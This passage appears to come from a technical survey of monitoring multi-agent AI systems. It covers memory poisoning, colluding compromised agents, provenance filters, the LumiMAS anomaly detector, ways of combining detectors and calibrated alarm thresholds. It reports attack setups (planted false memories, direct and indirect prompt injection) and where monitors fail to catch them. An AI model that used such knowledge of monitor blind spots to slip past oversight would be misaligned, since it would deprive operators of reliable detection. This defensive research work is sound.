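*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured the damage from false content in shared memory, but did not measure confidence, disagreement or unsupported claims. The study added 360 false statements to an assistant's stored conversations, three for each of 120 questions and about 1.2% of the memory. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A four-stage filter that screens every new entry blocked none of the 360, although it detected 83% of hidden instructions in another test. Hidden instructions have a recognisable form, whereas false statements look just like true ones. In the bus example, a checker that accepts memory as a source would find full support for the 52% figure, but one that has to trace the figure back to the transit agency's page can find the discrepancy.

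A compromised agent is easier to detect because the other agents still have uncorrupted information. The compromised agent's stated confidence is no use for detection, since the attacker can set it. But Jamshidi found that when one agent planted false claims, the team's average confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.73, and disagreement, measured by entropy, rose from 0.17 to 0.62. When two agents planted matching claims, confidence fell only to 0.84 and entropy rose only to 0.28. The second attack also spread fewer false claims, so collusion may explain only part of the difference. The rise in disagreement can also be brief, because agents in a discussion often converge even without an attacker.

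The share of unsupported claims should rise if the checker compares the researcher's note with the table the researcher read, as IntegrityGuard does, but not if it compares only the report with the note.

### Records of where content came from

Confidence, disagreement and unsupported claims can all miss an altered source, so operators also need provenance records, which show where each piece of content came from and how it reached the agents. The simplest version in He's thesis was a list of approved documents, each with a hash, which is a code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. A filter dropped every passage from a document not on the list. With the filter, accuracy on attacked questions rose from 42% to 86%, with no refusals and no measurable loss on other questions.

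The filter doesn't check whether a document is true, so if the intruder changed the transit agency's page before the operator approved it, the hash would match the false version. The system also built summaries of the people, things and rules mentioned in its documents, and these summaries carried no record of their origin. A few false values got past the filter through the summaries. So did the content of a genuine amendment that was missing from the list, which let the system answer 17 of 20 questions about the amendment. Every summary and handoff therefore has to keep the provenance label, including the note that a researcher sends to a writer.

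Another approach is to rank trusted content higher without excluding the rest. Karunanidhi's system adds a weighted trust score to a weighted measure of how closely a memory resembles the question. An untrusted memory outranks an ordinary one only if its advantage in similarity exceeds

0.7 × (trust weight) / (similarity weight).

With the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the threshold is 0.175. The planted statements had an advantage of 0.32, which is above the threshold, so the ranking hardly affected them and accuracy stayed at 32%. Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 raised the threshold to 0.54 and accuracy to 48%, but they also excluded almost all untrusted content. When the only correct evidence had arrived through an untrusted channel, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved material may be untrusted, but has not tested this.

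Published guidance puts most weight on checking content before it enters memory. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, a page of advice from Amazon's cloud-computing business, asks operators to

- compare each output with reference material before storing it, and use a second model as a judge when the stakes are high;
- avoid relying on the model that wrote the output to report its own uncertainty;
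- store the confidence score and the result of the check with each memory entry;
- when a check fails, flag everything that the agent wrote in that session and alert the agents that may have read it.

This advice is mainly about hallucinations. An altered page would pass the first check if the page itself were the reference. The last two steps would still help, because once somebody discovers the false figure, the operator can find the entries and reports that used it. The operator could also use provenance records to see whether five agents that agree on 52% all took it from the same page.

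*From Spark to Fire* describes a system that uses such records while the agents work. It splits every message into claims and compares them with those it has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from confirmed ones, returns contradictory claims to the sender for correction, and treats the rest as uncertain. Depending on the setting, it looks up all uncertain claims, only those from influential agents, or none. If it looks up none, it passes the uncertain claims on with a warning label.

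In tests on three frameworks, the setting that used the fewest tokens kept the planted error out of the final output in 89% of runs. The strictest setting kept it out in 94%, but used 2.7 times as many tokens per usable result. When agents only reviewed their own messages, the error stayed out in 32% of runs. Two other defences kept it out in 79% and 76% of runs, but produced a usable result without the error in only 11% and 16%.

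Detection alone had almost no effect. When the system screened claims but did not block them or send them back, 3% of runs ended without the error, compared with 2% with no defence. The full results also depend on the knowledge base that the system's developers built for checking claims. If an operator's knowledge base contained the altered page, the system could confirm the false figure.

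## Monitors that combine signals across a whole system

The checks described so far each examine one thing, such as an answer, a note or a tool call, and each misses some kinds of error. An operator can use several of them together or monitor the whole run for anything unusual. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. It logs what every agent does, flags runs that differ from normal ones, and tries to explain what went wrong.

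### The three layers of LumiMAS

The first layer is the log, which records when each agent starts and finishes and every language-model call, tool call and error message, along with the text, duration and number of tokens. The same format works for CrewAI and LangGraph, two popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems.

The second layer consists of small neural networks called autoencoders, which learn to compress their input and rebuild it. An autoencoder that has seen only normal runs rebuilds normal runs well and unusual ones badly, so the size of the rebuilding error can serve as an alarm score. Solomon and colleagues collected more than 2,000 normal runs of each application and built three detectors:

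- The performance detector reads 35 figures per agent, such as its running time, its token count, its failed tool calls and how often it repeated an action.
- The text detector reads a list of numbers that represents the meaning of each model output.
- The combined detector takes the compressed versions from the other two, then compresses and rebuilds them together.

In the third layer, two language-model agents read the log of each flagged run. One either names the type of failure or cancels the alarm by declaring the run normal. The other names the agent that introduced the problem.

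None of this measures confidence, disagreement or support from sources. LumiMAS relies on failures looking unusual. If the cold-weather researcher in the bus example followed links in circles for ten minutes, its running time and token count would stand out. But the note "range falls 32% in winter" is about as long as a correct note and uses nearly the same words, so LumiMAS would probably not detect that the note had left out a condition.

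### Detection rates, false alarms and speed

The main tests used five applications, each with three to five agents running on GPT-4o mini. Each test set had 100 failed runs and 100 normal ones. Some failures arose naturally in two question-answering applications that Solomon and colleagues designed to provoke invented or stereotyped answers. The researchers caused the other failures by adding instructions or false information to the user's request (direct injection), setting up a web page that sent agents from link to link (indirect injection), or planting false content in a database (memory poisoning).

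The table compares the combined detector with GPT-4o used as a judge of each agent's input and output. The direct injection row averages three attacks.

| Failure | LumiMAS: caught | LumiMAS: false alarms | Judge: caught | Judge: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Direct injection | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Indirect injection | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
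| Memory poisoning | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

With the three direct injections counted separately, LumiMAS caught 77% of failures on average and raised false alarms on 27% of normal runs. The judge caught 81% of failures but raised false alarms on 40% of normal runs. To detect hallucinations, Solomon and colleagues also tried repeated sampling, running each agent's task three extra times. This caught 83% of hallucinations but flagged 46% of normal runs.

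How the combined detector compares with the judge depends a lot on the set-up. As the judge, GPT-4o mini caught twice as many hallucinations as GPT-4o, with slightly fewer false alarms. In a travel-planning application built on LangGraph, the GPT-4o judge caught all the runs with planted misinformation and flagged 10% of normal runs, while the combined detector caught 74% of the runs with misinformation and flagged 38% of normal ones.

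Solomon and colleagues' text detector performed better overall than their combined detector, although they call the combined one the most stable of their three. Averaged over the same seven failures, the combined detector caught 79% with 25% false alarms, so adding the performance figures made the monitor slightly worse. On memory poisoning, it flagged normal runs more often than poisoned ones. Merging the two kinds of data before compressing them worked better, catching 82% with 23% false alarms, although this version did worse on hallucinations and bias.

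LumiMAS's clearest advantage is speed. The combined detector takes 0.057 seconds per run, compared with 8.4 seconds for the judge, and makes no paid model calls. These figures measure computing time, not how far an error has spread before the detector flags it.

Half of LumiMAS's test runs were failures. If only one run in ten failed, a monitor with its average rates would flag 317 of 1,000 runs, and only 77 of those would be failures. In a comparison, adding the third layer, an agent that classifies failures, cut the false-alarm rate from 28% to 10% but also reduced the share of failures caught from 76% to 68%. If one run in ten failed, this would raise the share of flagged runs that are real failures from about a quarter to 43%. The agent is less reliable at identifying the type of failure, since it often mistook attacks for ordinary hallucinations.

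### Either alarm, both alarms or a weighted sum

LumiMAS merges its data inside a neural network, but an operator can also combine the alarms from separate detectors. Suppose two detectors each catch 70% of wrong outputs and mistakenly flag 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent. Flagging an output when either detector fires would catch 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% of the wrong outputs and flag 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the good ones. Requiring both to fire would catch 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the wrong outputs and flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the good ones.

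Now suppose the detectors overlap, firing together on 60% of the wrong outputs and 6% of the good ones. At least one then fires on 70 + 70 − 60 = 80% of the wrong outputs and 10 + 10 − 6 = 14% of the good ones. Each cell below gives the share of wrong outputs caught and the share of good outputs flagged.

| Rule | Independent | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 70% / 10% | 70% / 10% |
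| Alarm if either fires | 91% / 19% | 80% / 14% |
| Alarm if both fire | 49% / 1% | 60% / 6% |

Adding a third independent detector can raise the catch rate and lower the false-alarm rate at the same time. An alarm that requires two of the three detectors to fire catches 78% of wrong outputs and flags only 3% of good ones. If the detectors overlap completely, adding more changes nothing. Detectors can also miss the same errors but raise different false alarms. In the worst case, the "either" rule would still catch only 70% of wrong outputs and would flag 20% of good ones.

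Signals often miss some of the same errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tests two uncertainty scores on a model that answers questions about images. One score caught 88.5% of hallucinations and the other caught 90.6%. Flagging an answer when either score flagged it caught 92.4%, compared with the 98.9% expected if their misses were independent.

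A third option is to weight each signal by how much it changes the odds of an error. In the example, an alarm is seven times as likely for a wrong output as for a good one, so each alarm multiplies the odds by seven. Silence is a third as likely for a wrong output as for a good one, so it divides the odds by three. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the odds start at 1 to 9, and two alarms raise them to 49 to 9, a probability of 84%. This calculation is correct for independent detectors. In the overlapping case, 60 wrong outputs and 54 good ones out of 1,000 set off both alarms, so the true probability is 53%. The calculation overestimates it because it counts the shared evidence twice.

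*Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of weighting to combine confidence with feedback from tools, such as whether a search returned any new documents. It shows that adding up K confidence scores as though they were independent exaggerates the evidence by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the scores. This factor, which also reduces the effective number of votes among correlated judges, is 5.5 for ten steps with a correlation of 0.5. One version of the method therefore learns from labelled runs how much to shrink the total.

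They tested the method on 15 sets of coding, search and interactive tasks, using a score that is 0 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, adding tool feedback to stated confidence raised the score from 0.32 to 0.44. An agent whose searches keep returning the same pages may still be confident, and the feedback corrects for that. On CRAG, another set of search questions, tool feedback ranked answers no better than chance, and adding it to confidence lowered the score. The version that shrinks the total averaged 0.450 across all 15 sets, against 0.424 for logistic regression, a standard way of learning weights.

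The simpler versions performed well with only 30 to 50 labelled runs, while logistic regression was close to random with fewer than 50.

Other studies found little or no benefit from combining signals. Zhao and colleagues report that learned weights did no better than an average of the rankings from a surrogate's scores. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) finds that adding stated confidence to a measure of an agent's behavioral consistency did not improve failure detection. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, combined two detectors of unusual runs. Across eight datasets, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.802 and 0.807 for the detectors alone, but on seven of the eight it did no better than the better single detector for that dataset. The combination is therefore mainly useful when an operator doesn't know which detector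 suits the system.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Whatever score the operator uses, somebody has to choose the threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a way to do this that limits the false-alarm rate. A second model, the verifier, scores the text after every step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. To set it, the operator collects n good runs and counts how many of them, k, would set off an alarm at each possible threshold. The operator then picks the highest threshold for which

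(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. With 100 good runs and a limit of 10%, k can be at most 9, because 10/101 is just under 10%. The added 1 allows for the chance that the sample makes the monitor look better than it is.

The method guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most ε on new runs, averaged over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A particular set can still give a threshold that is too high. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version that holds for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets, but its threshold is lower and catches fewer errors.

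Both versions limit the share of good runs that get flagged, but neither guarantees the monitor's precision. The operator can instead limit the share of wrong runs that the monitor misses, but then has to accept however many false alarms result.

The monitor ignores earlier scores once they have passed the threshold. Schirmer and colleagues compared it with e-valuator, which learns how the whole series of scores differs between right and wrong runs. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary that calls the simple version CRC Monitor (for conformal risk control), gives these figures for a false-alarm limit of 20%:

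| Test | CRC Monitor: caught | e-valuator: caught | CRC Monitor: average alarm point | e-valuator: average alarm point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful outputs (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations (Red Teaming) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

One calibrated score thus nearly matched the series on three of the four tests but did much worse on the fourth. It gave earlier alarms on both mathematics tests. One reason a series sometimes helps may be that a detector can add up small deviations across steps. In Dubey's results, a detector that did this caught more failures than one that judged each step separately, by 9 percentage points when the failure had at most three steps to develop and by 40 points when it had nine or more.

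The choice of score mattered more than the choice of method. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions when they used scores from a verifier trained on mathematical reasoning, but only about half when they used Mistral's own token probabilities.

Schirmer and colleagues tested single models, but a multi-agent system gives a monitor many more chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check produces a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks and a 64% chance over twenty. The operator of the bus system should therefore set the threshold on whole reports, using the most suspicious score across all the agents in each good run.

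Gao also shows that, when calibrating a monitor, an operator needs at least 59 independent good cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, even if none of those cases sets off an alarm. Ten runs of the same task do not count as ten independent cases. In one test, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe action when Gao set the threshold for 5% false alarms. Two related monitors with thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 19% and 20%. The test had fewer unsafe cases than Gao had planned for, so the zero is only a rough result, but it illustrates that a high AUROC does not guarantee good detection at a strict threshold.

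### When the model, prompt or tools change

These guarantees assume that new runs resemble the ones used for calibration. Suppose 9 of 100 good bus reports scored below the threshold during calibration. The provider then updates the writer's model, which starts using shorter sentences, and the verifier scores all its reports slightly lower. Perhaps 30 of every 100 good reports now set off an alarm. A new prompt could also cause more false alarms, or it could make wrong reports sound more fluent and lift their scores above the threshold, so that they pass without an alarm. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) states that such shifts void the guarantee.

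Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and tested it on runs by Llama 3.1 8B doing comparable tasks with the same tools. The monitor's AUROC was only 0.527, and it flagged 75% of the healthy runs. Recalibrating it on Llama's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the poor result came from the old calibration.

LumiMAS has the same weakness. When Solomon and colleagues gave a travel planner's agents a new weather tool, false alarms rose from 25% to 89% of normal runs, because any use of the tool looked abnormal. Rewording one agent's description raised them only to 27%. Retraining takes about an hour on an ordinary processor, but the operator must first collect new normal runs.

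The weights that Vazhentsev and colleagues learned transferred better. They worked almost as well after a change of model or agent software, as long as the type of task stayed the same, while logistic regression lost much of its accuracy. Transferring the weights between household tasks in a text-based simulation and software engineering reduced their ranking accuracy to about chance, and the method needed 10 to 15 labelled runs of the new task type to beat plain confidence scores.

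A sudden change in the number of alarms can reveal some of these problems, but not errors that no longer set off alarms. An operator can check for such errors by rerunning a set of tasks with known answers after every change to a model, prompt or tool.

Some checks need no calibration. In Dubey's tasks, agents looked up figures and reported a total. One program recomputed the total from the tool results the agent had received, and another checked that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms on 63 good runs, whereas the monitor of unusual behaviour caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of good runs. On 120 later runs, the same checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. Gurram's general rules for tool errors and unsupported numbers did little better than chance, so the advantage probably comes from fitting the checks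 closely to the task. Dubey's checks still miss a total computed from the wrong tool result.

### What to do after an alarm

When a monitor flags an output, an operator can hold it, have the agent check its work again, ask another agent, or send the case to a person. Holding takes the least time and computation, but every false alarm then loses an output. The other responses can save some of those outputs and correct some errors.

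Dubey tested several ways of having the agent try again, using 55 runs with wrong answers that the two programs had flagged. The software rolled each run back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then let the agent continue from there. The control was a plain rerun, since an agent may get the answer right on a second try by luck.

| What the agent received | Runs corrected | Model calls per corrected run |
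|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (plain rerun) | 16% | 14.7 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |
| An instruction to check again | 36% | 5.8 |
| The check's finding, with figures | 36% | 8.1 |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 6.4 |

Telling the agent which check had failed raised the success rate over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. It broke no correct runs because the programs had not flagged any. It was the only option whose advantage over a plain rerun remained statistically significant after Dubey corrected for testing several options. Giving the agent the figures did not help more than naming the check, although 26 of the 55 messages with figures contained the right total. The agents ran on small models and the errors were mostly arithmetic, so the percentages may not apply to research reports.

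In a smaller test, retrying corrected four of five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but it did not help when a tool was broken, because the agent received the same broken result again. The best response then was to stop early, which ended a loop after 10 steps that would have run for 30. In the bus example, the system would have to roll back to the researcher, because rerunning the writer cannot restore the lost condition.

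Pitre and colleagues use early warnings to predict particular errors in debates. They likewise suggest matching the response to the error, for instance by checking evidence before agents agree too early.

A second model helps most when it detects errors that the monitor misses. Dubey had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge a sample of runs, and it caught 55% of failures while flagging 5% of healthy runs. It caught every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted content. The monitor caught all the corrupted-content cases in the same runs. Using the judge only to confirm the monitor's alarms applies the "both" rule and gives up this advantage. In a simulation that used the judge's measured error rates, calling it only on suspicious steps took 6% as many calls as judging every step but caught only 43% as many failures.

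Neither Dubey nor Solomon and colleagues measured how well people handle alarms, but the number of alarms alone can be a problem. At LumiMAS's average detection and false-alarm rates, if one run in ten fails, a person would have to read about four flagged runs to find one that had failed.

### How many operators measure output quality

Many organisations have no such monitoring. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article on the news site Help Net Security, reports that 62% of respondents often rely on AI agents to find out why a system has failed, but 56% cannot measure the quality of the agents' output.

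In the same survey, 85% said it was important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they could reliably catch it. If all respondents answered both questions, at least 14% said they could reliably catch invented answers but could not measure output quality. The 58% is therefore better read as a measure of respondents' confidence than of their ability to detect invented answers.

About half the respondents to Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026) said their monitoring tools were not built for AI, and 38% said their organisation had not decided which team is responsible for a misbehaving agent. Splunk has a commercial interest in such findings, and the report promotes monitoring as the remedy. But the survey covers people who run computer systems for a living, so organisations without such staff may well measure less.
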